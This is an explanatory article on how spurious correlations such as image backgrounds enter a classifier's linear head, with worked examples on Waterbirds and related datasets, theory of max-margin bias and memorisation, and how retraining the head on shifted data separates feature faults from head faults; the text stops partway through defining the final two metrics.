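# Spurious correlations in a classifier's linear head, and how retraining the head on shifted data tests the features beneath it

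## What do the head and the features of a classifier each do?

A neural classifier is a network that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its designers train it on labelled examples, and it learns to use whatever in them helps to predict the label. Suppose that the classes are waterbirds and landbirds, and that nearly all the waterbirds in the training photographs appear in front of water. The classifier does well on more photographs of the same kind, but it labels a gull in front of a bamboo forest a landbird. The background evidently caused this error, but the error alone doesn't show how. The network may never have learned to recognise a gull, or it may have learned to do so well and then, in its last step, given the forest more weight than the bird.

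Such correlations are common in ordinary data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, point out that most "butterfly" photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, also show flowers. They also cite networks that were trained to recognise pneumonia but relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from particular hospitals.

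### The backbone and the head

Most classifiers of this kind divide into two parts, which Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, write as *f* and *c*. The backbone *f* turns an input *x* into a vector of numbers, the features. In ResNet-50, the image network behind many of the experiments on this subject, the backbone is some fifty layers deep and puts out 2,048 numbers per image. The head *c* is the single linear layer that follows. With two classes it amounts to one weighted sum:

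score(*x*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*x*) + *w*₀

A positive score means "waterbird" and a negative one "landbird". The backbone finds shapes, edges and textures, and the head only computes a weighted sum of the resulting features. If no weighted sum of the features separates the two kinds of bird, changing the head's weights can't fix the classifier. If some weighted sum does separate them, the trained head may still use a different one.

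Logistic regression, the usual way to choose the weights, converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and picks the weights that make the labels in the data most probable. Training only the head this way, with the backbone frozen, is called linear probing. It is ordinary logistic regression with the network's features as inputs, and it takes very little computing time. The new head can be trained on different examples from those used to train the backbone.

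The original training run usually trains the head and the features together by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means minimising the average loss over the training set. That average weights every example equally, so a kind of example that makes up one per cent of the data gets one per cent of the weight.

The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature. Strictly, a feature is one of the numbers in the vector. More loosely, it is a property of the input that the vector encodes, possibly across many of those numbers, such as the bird or the background in a photograph. A core feature, such as the bird, determines the label in every environment. A spurious feature, such as the background, predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

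### Waterbirds

The standard test case is a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted each one onto a new background. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

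A group, in this setting, is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four of them, and the 4,795 training images fall out as follows:

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

Published papers disagree about which groups these counts belong to. Kirichenko and colleagues name waterbirds on water as their first group and landbirds on land as their last, then list the sizes as 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057, which would make most of the dataset waterbirds. The table of counts in *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) has the same assignment. Both readings satisfy the 95% rule, but Sagawa and colleagues settle the question in the dataset's own paper, where they state that the smallest group, with 56 examples, is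 waterbirds on land. The group table in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) matches their account.

The validation and test sets contain the same four kinds of image as the training set but in different proportions, with half the birds of each class on land and half on water. For a network trained on Waterbirds, images that follow the training proportions are in-distribution (ID) data, and images that follow other proportions are out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

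Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, and some of its labels are known to be wrong. Hill and colleagues note the errors but use the uncorrected labels for comparison. Researchers still use the dataset. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, uses it to look for directions in a network's features that correspond to the background. When the examples for that search were chosen by naive random sampling, the resulting directions corresponded to the bird instead, so the benchmark now contrasts birds of one class on the two backgrounds. Results are harder to interpret for today's multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. *SpurLens* (2025) found significant gaps on Waterbirds in every such model it examined, none of which it had trained on the dataset, but it warns that the models may simply have trouble with pasted images.

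### How a high average hides a failing group

A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water has excellent average accuracy on the training proportions, getting 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of 4,795 images right, or 95.0%. But it is wrong on every landbird on water and every waterbird on land, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group fares worst, is zero. On the evenly split test set, it gets exactly half the images right, which is no better than chance.

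The smaller a group is, the less it affects overall accuracy. A classifier that misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land and nothing else would still be 98.8% accurate.

Real networks fall somewhere between these cases. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds by ERM, its average test accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%. On the training images, it classified every group with 100% accuracy, including the 56 exceptions. A perfect training score for a rare group is therefore no evidence that the network has a rule for that group that works on new images, because it can memorise so few exceptions.

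The 97.3% figure estimates performance on ID data. Although the test set is evenly split, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data before averaging. If a classifier gets 60% of the waterbirds on land right and every other image right, its average weighted by training shares is 99.5%. A plain average over the 5,794 test images, of which 642 are waterbirds on land, gives about 95.6%. Kirichenko and colleagues also use the weighted average, and anyone comparing average accuracies between papers should first check which average each paper uses.

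The test set was split evenly so that accuracy on waterbirds on land could be measured more precisely. Under the 95% rule, it would have held only about 64 of these images, and an accuracy near 60% would have had a standard error of about six percentage points. With 642 images, the standard error is about two points.

### The other datasets

Five more datasets recur in the experiments. Three of them have named groups, as Waterbirds does.

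- CelebA consists of celebrity portraits in which the label is hair colour, blond or not, and the spurious feature is gender: only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, with negation words such as "never" as the spurious sign of contradiction.
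- CivilComments consists of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or a gender.

Hill and colleagues caution that worst-group figures from the two versions of CivilComments in circulation are not comparable, because one version merges all the identities into a single yes-or-no attribute and the other keeps them separate.

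The remaining two come from *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts that arise in practice. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled it because robustness to synthetic shifts may not transfer to real ones.

- Camelyon17 consists of small patches of lymph-node tissue, and the task is to detect tumour in patches from a hospital that supplied none of the training data.
- FMoW consists of satellite images, which the classifier must sort into 62 categories of building or land use, with test images from later years than the training images and with accuracy compared across world regions.

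Koh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift in these datasets. In a subpopulation shift, every kind of example occurs in training and only the proportions change. CivilComments is their example, and Waterbirds also fits. In domain generalisation, the test data come from sources absent from training, such as the new hospital in Camelyon17. FMoW combines the two. The kind of shift affects what researchers can measure. The spurious feature in Waterbirds is known because the dataset's creators pasted it into the images. In Camelyon17 the shift can be subtle and hard to identify, as Shi and colleagues observe of realistic datasets generally, and researchers usually report average accuracy at the new hospital.

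### Two faults with the same accuracy

A classifier may fail on OOD data because its backbone produces features that lack information the task requires. It may also fail because its head gives too much weight to other information, even when the features contain what the task requires.

A toy version of Waterbirds shows the difference. The bird feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. Network A's backbone produces only the background feature, and its head gives that feature a weight of 1. Network B's backbone produces both features, and its head gives the bird feature a weight of 1 and the background feature a weight of 2. The last column shows network B with those two weights swapped.

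| Group | Correct sign | Score of A | Score of B | Score of B, weights exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | − | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Landbird on water | − | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Waterbird on land | + | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Waterbird on water | + | +1 | +3 | +3 |

Networks A and B make identical predictions on every image, so both score 95.0% on the training proportions, 50% on the evenly split test set and zero on the worst group. Changing two numbers in B's head makes it correct on every image, but no change to A's head can do that, because A's features are identical for a gull and a sparrow in the same forest. Fixing A requires retraining its backbone on other data or with another objective.

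Adding up separate contributions from bird and background roughly matches how at least one real network behaves. Kirichenko and colleagues fed a network trained on Waterbirds the bird alone, the background alone and the two combined, and the scores for the combined image were close to the sum of the other two. They argue that real networks mostly resemble B, whereas much of the earlier work had attributed the errors to the features and concluded that the whole network needed more careful training. A network may also have both problems, encoding the bird only faintly and giving the background too much weight. The practical question is then how much of the lost accuracy comes from the features and how much from the head.

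Ordinary OOD accuracy cannot distinguish A from B. In the usual procedure, as Shi and colleagues describe it, the head learns from the same ID data as the backbone, and the OOD score measures the two together. A larger test set or a finer division into groups would not help, because A and B agree on every image one could add. Telling them apart requires holding the features fixed and fitting a new head on data in which the background no longer predicts the label.

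## Why does a linear head use a spurious feature when a better one is available?

Network B's features represented the bird, but its head still gave the background twice as much weight as the bird. Ordinary training can produce such weights in several ways, which differ in what data a new head would need to do better.

### When the core feature is noisy

A backbone's bird feature is rarely exactly +1 or −1. When a bird is small, blurred or half hidden, the feature may fall between those values or even have the wrong sign. Let *y* be the label, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, with both equally common. Let the core feature x_c follow a normal distribution with mean *y* and standard deviation 1, so that about 16% of waterbirds have a negative value. The spurious feature *a* is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background, and it equals *y* in 95% of examples. Given the label,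 the two features are independent.

The best possible head for ID data then follows from Bayes' rule. The log-odds that the bird is a waterbird are the sum of two terms:

- from the core feature, ½(x_c + 1)² − ½(x_c − 1)² = 2x_c
- from the background, *a* × ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94*a*

score = 2x_c + 2.94*a*

No classifier that uses these two features is more accurate on ID data, and logistic regression converges to these weights as the ID sample grows. But a typical waterbird on land has x_c = 1 and *a* = −1, which gives a score of 2 − 2.94 = −0.94, so the head labels it a landbird.

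The head classifies a waterbird on water correctly whenever x_c exceeds −1.47, which is 2.47 standard deviations below the mean, so its accuracy there is 99.3%. It classifies a waterbird on land correctly only when x_c exceeds +1.47, which is 0.47 standard deviations above the mean, so its accuracy there is 31.8%. By symmetry, its accuracy on landbirds is 99.3% on land and 31.8% on water. Here and below, the majority is the examples whose background matches the label, and the minority is the rest.

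| Head | Majority | Minority | ID average | Evenly split test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x_c + 2.94*a* | 99.3% | 31.8% | 96.0% | 65.6% |
| core feature only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| background only | 100% | 0% | 95.0% | 50.0% |

Using the background raises ID accuracy by 12 points over the core-only head but lowers accuracy on the evenly split test set by 18.5 points. The last row also shows that, on ID data, a head that uses both features is only one point better than one that uses only the background, so anyone judging heads by ID accuracy would hardly notice whether a head used the bird at all.

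The size of this problem depends on the noise. Reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 raises the weight on x_c to 8 but leaves the weight on *a* at 2.94. Minority accuracy rises to 89.7%, compared with 97.7% for the core-only head. The problem disappears if there is no noise. It also disappears if the background matches the label in only half of the examples used to fit the head, because the background's term is then ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.

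*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves a trade-off of this kind, between a model's test loss and its reliance on the spurious correlation, in a much more general regression setting. Some reliance can therefore improve performance as long as the test data are in-distribution.

In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out an obvious gap in this account. In Waterbirds and many other tasks, the object's shape completely determines the label, so the background adds no information, yet trained classifiers still use it. Noise in the backbone's representation of the bird, which may be present even when the photograph is clear, could explain some of this. But Nagarajan and colleagues show that the failure can occur even with perfect core features, and their explanation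 depends on how gradient descent picks a head.

### Which of the perfect heads does training pick?

A ResNet-50 gives the head so many features relative to the number of training images in Waterbirds that many different heads may classify every training example correctly. If so, the data are linearly separable and the logistic loss has no minimum, because doubling all the weights of such a head makes every score more confident and lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore keeps lengthening the weight vector, but the head's predicted labels depend only on the vector's direction.

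Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of the max-margin classifier for every separable dataset, even though the loss includes neither a margin constraint nor a norm penalty. An example's margin is *y* times its score, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The max-margin classifier is the head with the smallest squared norm (the sum of its squared weights) among all heads that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

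This happens because an example with a large margin *M* contributes about e^(−M) to the loss and to the gradient. If one example has a margin of 10 and another a margin of 12, the first contributes about 7 times as much as the second. Doubling the weights raises the margins to 20 and 24, and the ratio to about 55. As training goes on, nearly all of the update comes from the examples with the smallest margins, which define the max-margin head.

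The head's direction converges very slowly to the max-margin direction. Over *t* steps, the loss falls in proportion to 1/*t*, but the distance between the two directions typically falls only in proportion to 1/ln *t*. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) finds the same rate for large constant step sizes. Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive methods such as Adam lead to a different solution. Adding a penalty on the squared norm and shrinking it towards zero also leads to the max-margin head, but a penalty of fixed size generally doesn't.

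In the simplest case, the max-margin head doesn't use the background. Nagarajan and colleagues consider a dataset with four distinct points, where the core feature equals *y* and the background is +B or −B. If w_c is the weight on the core feature and w_s the weight on the background, the margin constraint is w_c + B·w_s ≥ 1 for majority examples and w_c − B·w_s ≥ 1 for minority examples. A positive w_s loosens the majority constraint but requires a larger w_c to meet the minority one, so the smallest weights that satisfy both are w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. This holds however strong the correlation is, provided that the dataset contains at least one minority example from each class. Training long enough would therefore remove the head's reliance on the background in this toy problem.

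### Memorising the exceptions

Real features offer something that the four-point dataset lacks, which is a way to fit the minority examples one by one. Suppose again that the core coordinate equals *y* exactly, and let the spurious coordinate be 5*a*, so that the background produces larger numbers than the bird. In addition, give each of the *m* minority examples in the training set a private coordinate that equals 20*y* for that example and zero for all others. It stands for whatever is peculiar to one photograph, such as an odd reflection or a branch across the frame. (Majority examples get no private coordinate, which keeps the algebra short.)

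If u_i is the weight on the *i*-th private coordinate, the max-margin head minimises w_c² + w_s² + u_1² + … + u_m² under two kinds of constraint:

- majority example: w_c + 5w_s ≥ 1
- minority example *i*: w_c − 5w_s + 20u_i ≥ 1

The solution that uses only the better feature sets w_c = 1 and every other weight to zero, so its squared norm is 1. A head that relies on the background alone can fit the whole majority with w_s = 0.2, which contributes only 0.04 to the squared norm. This leaves each minority example with a margin of −1. Giving each of those examples a private weight of 0.1 raises its margin to +1 and adds 0.01 to the squared norm. With ten minority examples, the total is 0.14, far below 1.

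The best head mixes the two strategies. Both constraints hold with equality at the optimum, so w_c = 1 − 5w_s and u_i = w_s/2. Substituting these leaves a function of w_s alone, (1 − 5w_s)² + w_s² + m·w_s²/4, and setting its derivative to zero gives

w_s = 10/(52 + m/2)

A new minority example has none of the private coordinates the head has put weight on, so its margin is w_c − 5w_s = 1 − 10w_s.

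| Minority examples in training | w_c | w_s | Squared norm | Margin on every training example | Margin on a new minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.175 | 0.12 | 1 | −0.75 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.098 | 0.51 | 1 | +0.02 |

With ten exceptions in the training set, the head gets every new exception wrong, even though a perfect core feature is available. The margin on new exceptions is positive only when the training set contains more than 96 exceptions. Every training example has a margin of exactly 1 in both cases, so you can't tell from the training results whether the head will get new exceptions right. The ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds fits this pattern, since it is perfect on the training exceptions but not on new ones.

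We can refit the head on held-out examples from both groups. If these examples have no private coordinates of their own, the head can fit the exceptions only through w_c and w_s, because the private coordinates of the training photographs are all zero on the new ones. The constraints reduce to w_c + 5w_s ≥ 1 and w_c − 5w_s ≥ 1, as in the four-point dataset, and the max-margin solution is w_c = 1, w_s = 0. In this idealised case, the held-out sample must contain some minority examples that the original head hasn't already fitted, but it doesn't have to be balanced.

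Nagarajan and colleagues call the general version of this a geometric skew. They start from an observation about real data: the more examples a max-margin head has to separate, the larger its norm becomes. (They suspect that larger samples simply contain more rare and difficult examples, but they don't claim to have explained it.) Separating only the minority with core features therefore takes a much smaller norm than separating everything. A head can save norm by letting the background handle the majority and using the core features just for the small remainder. With *r* as the ratio of the two norms, minority to whole, and a background feature of ±1, their theorem bounds the spurious weight:

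1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

If *r* is close to 1, the upper bound forces w_s towards zero. If *r* is 0.01, w_s is at least 0.8, so flipping the background takes at least 1.6 off the margin of an example that had a margin of 1. The lower bound is uninformative once *r* exceeds a quarter, so the theorem is strongest when the minority is tiny. It also assumes that the background is independent of the core features within each class. My private coordinates above would violate this assumption if they were counted as core features.

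Nagarajan and colleagues split handwritten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and added one coordinate for a background colour. They raised the correlation between colour and class step by step during training and reversed it completely at test time. As the training correlation rose, the max-margin head's accuracy on the reversed data fell steadily. A ResNet lost at least 10 points of accuracy in a similar test on small colour photographs, with a coloured line as the spurious feature.

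### Why larger models can do worse

If memorising exceptions is part of the problem, the problem should be worse in models with more capacity to memorise. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this by varying model size in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). During training, they counted errors in small groups more heavily so that each group had the same total weight in the loss.

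Among ResNets of increasing width trained on CelebA, the narrowest had a worst-group test error of 25.6% and couldn't fit its training data perfectly. The widest reached zero training error, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, logistic regression on random combinations of a frozen network's features had a worst-group error of 26.6% with 90 combinations, and at least 42.4% when the model was large enough to fit every training example. Average error fell as the models grew on both datasets.

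Sagawa and colleagues explain this by comparing how many examples the head must memorise under each strategy. A head that uses the background must memorise the minority examples, while one that uses a noisy core feature must memorise every example, from any group, whose noise is too large. They prove that the squared norm of the first kind of head need only grow with the number of minority examples, while that of the second grows with the size of the whole training set. When the minority is small enough, the head therefore uses the background. In simulations, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group when the spurious features were replaced with noise or the groups were made equal in size.

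The theorem guarantees a worst-group error of at least two thirds, but only when the training set has at least 100 minority examples and at least 2,000 majority examples for each of them, which is more than 200,000 in total. These conditions are rather extreme, so the simulations are better evidence for ordinary datasets. They show the same effect when the majority makes up 90% of the data.

The account also explains why giving rare examples more weight in the loss can fail. The max-margin constraints apply to each example separately, so multiplying an example's loss by ten leaves the solution unchanged. Throwing away majority examples does change it, because it reduces the number that a core-based head has to memorise. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues cut the training set to 3.4% of its size, with equal groups, and the worst-group error of a large model fell to 15.1%. (In the worked example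 above, discarding majority examples would achieve nothing, because its core feature is noiseless and the majority never needs memorising.)

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) analyse a linear task with a perfect core feature. They find that maximising the margin can make a model depend more on the spurious feature, even without overparameterisation.

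### Stopping before the end

Everything so far concerns the head that gradient descent approaches in the limit. In practice, training stops long before that, and Nagarajan and colleagues show that this creates a separate problem they call a statistical skew.

The four-point dataset shows it most clearly, because there the max-margin head gives the background no weight at all. Let the background be ±1 and let it match the label in a share *p* of the examples. With an exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss for large margins, the average loss is

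p·e^(−(w_c + w_s)) + (1 − p)·e^(−(w_c − w_s))

For any value of w_c, the loss is lowest at w_s = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or 1.47 when *p* is 0.95. Gradient descent brings w_s to about 1.47, where it stays, while w_c keeps growing roughly as ln *t*. The ratio w_s/w_c is about 0.24 at *t* = 1,000 and about 0.11 at *t* = 1,000,000. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider class of tasks, in which the influence of the spurious feature decays in proportion to 1/ln *t*, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

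In the four-point dataset, this does little harm, since w_c soon exceeds w_s and the head then classifies the minority correctly. The leftover weight becomes harmful when the background is stronger or the bird is fainter at test time than in training.

Nagarajan and colleagues devised an experiment to separate this effect from the geometric one in real networks. Their first dataset contained two copies of each image, one with the spurious feature matching the label and one with it contradicting the label. They built a second dataset by duplicating the matching copies until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the max-margin head is the same for both datasets and only the proportions differ. Networks trained on the second dataset were still more vulnerable when the spurious feature changed at test time, both on digits and on colour photographs.

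### Features with large variance

In the memorisation example, the spurious coordinate (the background) was 5*a* and the core coordinate (the bird) was *y*, so a weight of 0.2 on the background changed the head's output as much as a weight of 1 on the bird. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) generalise this observation in terms of variance in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*.

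First, describe the features by directions that are uncorrelated with each other in the training data. These are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalue λ_k is the variance along direction *k*. Next, divide the coordinate along each direction by its standard deviation, so that z_k = x_k/√λ_k has variance 1. To leave the scores unchanged, multiply the corresponding weight by the same amount, v_k = √λ_k·w_k. The size of v_k now measures how much direction *k* contributes to the variation in the score. In these terms the squared norm of the original weights is

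w_1² + w_2² + … = v_1²/λ_1 + v_2²/λ_2 + …

The max-margin head minimises this sum. A contribution of a given size adds a hundred times less to it along a direction with variance 100 than along one with variance 1. In the example with *y* and 5*a*, if the background matches the label 95% of the time, the two uncorrelated directions have variances of about 25.8 and 0.18. The higher-variance direction is almost entirely background.

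Whitening means fitting the head to the rescaled coordinates z_k instead of the original ones. The quantity to minimise is then v_1² + v_2² + …, so coordinates with large variance no longer count for less in the sum. The same argument applies without training to the limit if there is an ordinary penalty of fixed strength on the squared weights, because that penalty becomes the same weighted sum and whitening removes the weighting. Standardising, which rescales each of the original features to variance 1, is a weaker remedy because it leaves the correlations between them in place.

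Holstege and colleagues first tested whitening on synthetic data with a core feature, a spurious feature five times as large, and a varying number of noise features. The spurious feature matched the label in 90% of the 1,000 training examples and in half of the test examples. Ordinary logistic regression did worse as they added noise features, because it could use them to fit the training examples where the spurious feature didn't match the label. After whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise features than training examples, and well above the ordinary head's when there were more. They also derived a formula for the weights that the whitened max-margin head converges to when noise features outnumber training examples. With the values from their experiment, the formula gives a weight of 0.97 on the core feature and 0.004 on the spurious one.

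When the number of features is close to the number of examples, some directions have almost no variance in the sample, and dividing by such a small number greatly inflates noise. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjust the estimated variances before dividing.

The results on real benchmarks vary:

| Dataset | Effect of whitening on the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary linear head |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 13.5 points higher |
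| CelebA | significantly higher |
| MultiNLI | no significant difference |

The gain on Waterbirds required no group labels or knowledge of the spurious feature, which makes it useful evidence for the variance account. As the theory predicts, the ordinary heads relied on high-variance directions and the whitened heads on directions with much lower variance. On MultiNLI, the whitened head also used lower-variance directions, but its worst-group accuracy stayed about the same. Whitening helps only where the high-variance features are the spurious ones, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be features of that kind.

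Whitening also adds little to methods that already correct the head, such as deep feature reweighting (DFR), which fits the head to a sample with equal numbers from every group. Whitening improved DFR on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. It also can't undo memorisation of the kind in the worked example. Whitening amounts to minimising the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or more, and in that example every training margin is already exactly 1, so the whitened head is the same as the original apart from a small effect of centring the data.

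### How well does the max-margin account hold up?

Much of this theory describes the max-margin head, so it matters whether real heads come close to it. Hill and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain why discarding a trained head and fitting a new one on held-out data improves worst-group accuracy. Their initial hypothesis depended on how close real heads come to the max-margin head.

Their idea had two parts. The first was that neural collapse could bias the head. In neural collapse, which can happen during long training, all training examples of a class end up with nearly the same feature vector. That vector would mostly reflect the majority group, so a head fitted to it would be biased. The second part was that held-out examples wouldn't have collapsed, so gradient descent on them could find a max-margin head that treats the groups more equally. The experiments didn't support either part.

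Hill and colleagues tested for collapse by dividing the spread of features within each class by the spread between the class averages. This ratio should approach zero if the features collapse. On Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, it dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The ratios for training and held-out examples were within a factor of ten of each other.

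For ResNet-50, they computed the ratio on 100,352 numbers per image, 49 times the 2,048 that the head receives. That matches the size of the network's last layer of features before it averages them over 49 positions in the image. Differences in where the bird appears could keep the ratio high in the larger set of numbers even if the averaged features had collapsed.

For the second part, they trained new heads on held-out features with plain gradient descent and measured the distance to the max-margin direction. The heads still hadn't converged after ten times the usual number of steps, as expected from the 1/ln *t* rate of Soudry and colleagues. They also checked whether a group's smallest margin on the held-out data predicted its accuracy on the test data. The correlations were weak to moderate on three datasets (about 0.28 on Waterbirds, 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA and 0.21 to 0.50 on MultiNLI)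 and close to zero on CivilComments. I read these results as a failure to find support rather than a refutation, because they come from three training runs per dataset, and the margin counts only correctly classified examples and isn't divided by the size of the weights.

These results do not affect the noisy-core mechanism, which follows from minimising the average loss and needs neither separable data nor endless training. They strengthen the statistical-skew explanation, because the skew results from the slowness that Hill and colleagues observed. The preference for large variance also holds, at least for heads trained with a weight penalty, because the argument of Holstege and colleagues for those heads does not require taking a limit.

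The exact max-margin formulas hold up less well because they describe an end point that standard training doesn't reach. The figures of −0.75 and +0.02 in the worked example therefore illustrate a tendency and don't predict what a real head would do. Stopping training early wouldn't make the head in that example rely less on the background, though. Starting from zero, the first step of gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the average of *y* times each feature. If the background matches the label 95% of the time, that average is 1 for the core coordinate and 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 for the spurious one, so after one step the head relies on the background even more heavily than the max-margin head does.

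Memorisation is harder to judge as an explanation. Networks reach perfect training accuracy on rare groups, which shows that they memorise, and Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with model size show that this can matter. But if memorisation were the head's main fault, refitting the head on unseen examples should help even when they are as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues found clear gains only when the new data were better balanced. That result fits the noisy core feature and the statistical skew better, since both depend directly on how often the background matches the label.

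## How does retraining the head on shifted data locate the fault?

The practice of refitting the head on a frozen backbone came from research on a different problem, datasets in which some classes have very few examples.

### From rare classes to rare groups

ImageNet-LT, a cut-down version of ImageNet, has 1,000 classes, each with between 5 and 1,280 training images. Classifiers trained on such data do badly on the rare classes, and by 2019 researchers had proposed many ways of rebalancing the training. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019), Kang, Xie and colleagues asked whether these methods improved the features or only moved the boundaries between classes.

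To find out, they trained a network in the ordinary way for 90 epochs and froze the backbone. They then gave the head new random weights and trained it for 10 more epochs, drawing every class equally often. Accuracy on a test set with equal classes changed as follows:

| Training images in the class | Original head | Retrained head |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 65.9% | 61.5% |
| 20 to 100 | 37.5% | 46.2% |
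| Fewer than 20 | 7.7% | 27.0% |
| All classes | 44.4% | 49.5% |

The original head had evidently failed to use a lot of the information about rare classes in the features. When Kang and colleagues trained the backbone along with the new head, overall accuracy was only 46.3%, or 48.8% with a tenth of the learning rate. Balanced sampling therefore helped most when it affected only the head.

They also traced the original head's fault to the lengths of its weight vectors. Each class has its own vector, and the vectors of common classes were longer, which gave those classes larger scores. Dividing each vector by a power of its length, without retraining, brought overall accuracy to 49.4%. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that retraining the head on balanced classes still helps the rare ones, even when the loss used to train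 the features already accounts for class frequencies.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, extended the procedure from rare classes to rare groups that go against a spurious correlation, such as the blond men in CelebA. They froze the features of a network trained by ERM and retrained the head after discarding examples from the large groups. They also tried keeping the original head and changing the score threshold between the two classes, with a separate threshold for each value of the spurious feature. This can work because the scores of a rare group are off by a fairly consistent amount, but it requires knowing the value of the spurious feature for every test image.

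Both corrections were competitive with methods that change how the whole network trains. With the correction, larger models could also do better on the worst group, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had found that they did worse. Menon and colleagues concluded that, in at least some settings, the bias is in the classification layer.

### The OOD probe, step by step

Shi and colleagues turned this kind of repair into a way of evaluating backbones, and proposed it as a standard protocol for research on distribution shift. With some details filled in, it runs as follows:

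1. Train the backbone *f* on ID data, keeping some ID data back for testing.
2. Freeze *f* and compute the features of every ID and OOD example.
3. Split the OOD data into a training part and a test part.
4. Fit two linear heads with the same solver, the ID head c_i on the ID training features and the OOD head c_o on the OOD training part.
5. Choose the strength of any weight penalty on separate validation data, or by cross-validation within the training part, and never on the test part.
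6. Score both heads on the same OOD test part, and score the ID head on the ID test data as well.
7. Repeat with other splits and other training runs, and report the spread along with the average.

On the two WILDS datasets, Shi and colleagues trained the OOD head on 10% of the original OOD test data and scored it on the other 90%, with ten-fold cross-validation over the split. They chose settings using WILDS's separate OOD validation set. They trained ten networks per method on Camelyon17, where results vary a lot between runs, and three on FMoW.

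Step 5 matters because the OOD sample is small. With 2,048 features and a few hundred images, a head can often fit its sample perfectly, and its accuracy on new images then depends heavily on the penalty. If you pick the penalty that does best on the test part, you overstate the OOD head's accuracy, and therefore the share of the failure that a new head can repair. Step 6 scores both heads on the same images partly to reduce noise, since an image that both heads get right, or both get wrong, doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy.

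Step 4 conceals a choice. The network already has a head, the one it learned together with its features, and one could score that head instead of fitting a new one on ID data. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, show how much this can matter. They froze several CelebA backbones and fitted new heads on the ordinary, unbalanced training data. These are the worst-group accuracies for two of the training methods:

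| How the network was trained | Its own head | New head, unbalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 40.0% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% |

Group DRO is a training method that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Its own head did well on the worst group, but a new head fitted to unbalanced data did about as badly on group DRO's features as on ERM's. New heads fitted to balanced data reached roughly 79% to 84% across the backbones tested. For group DRO, retraining on balanced data did about 40 points better than retraining on unbalanced data, but slightly worse than the network's own head. The 40-point gap reflects how a head fitted to biased data would behave on these features, so it doesn't show that the network's existing head is at fault.

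Deng and colleagues warn against reading their comparison as a causal decomposition, because they fitted their balanced and unbalanced heads with different solvers as well as different data. Using the same solver for both heads removes the solver difference. Shi and colleagues' ID and OOD heads still differ in sample size, since the OOD sample is usually much smaller.

### Splitting the drop in two

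The protocol yields three accuracies. Write acc_i for accuracy on the ID test data and acc_o for accuracy on the OOD test part, with the backbone and the head in brackets. Shi and colleagues define the linear head bias *b* and the shift sensitivity *s* as

b = acc_o(f, c_o) − acc_o(f, c_i)

s = acc_i(f, c_i) − acc_o(f, c_o)

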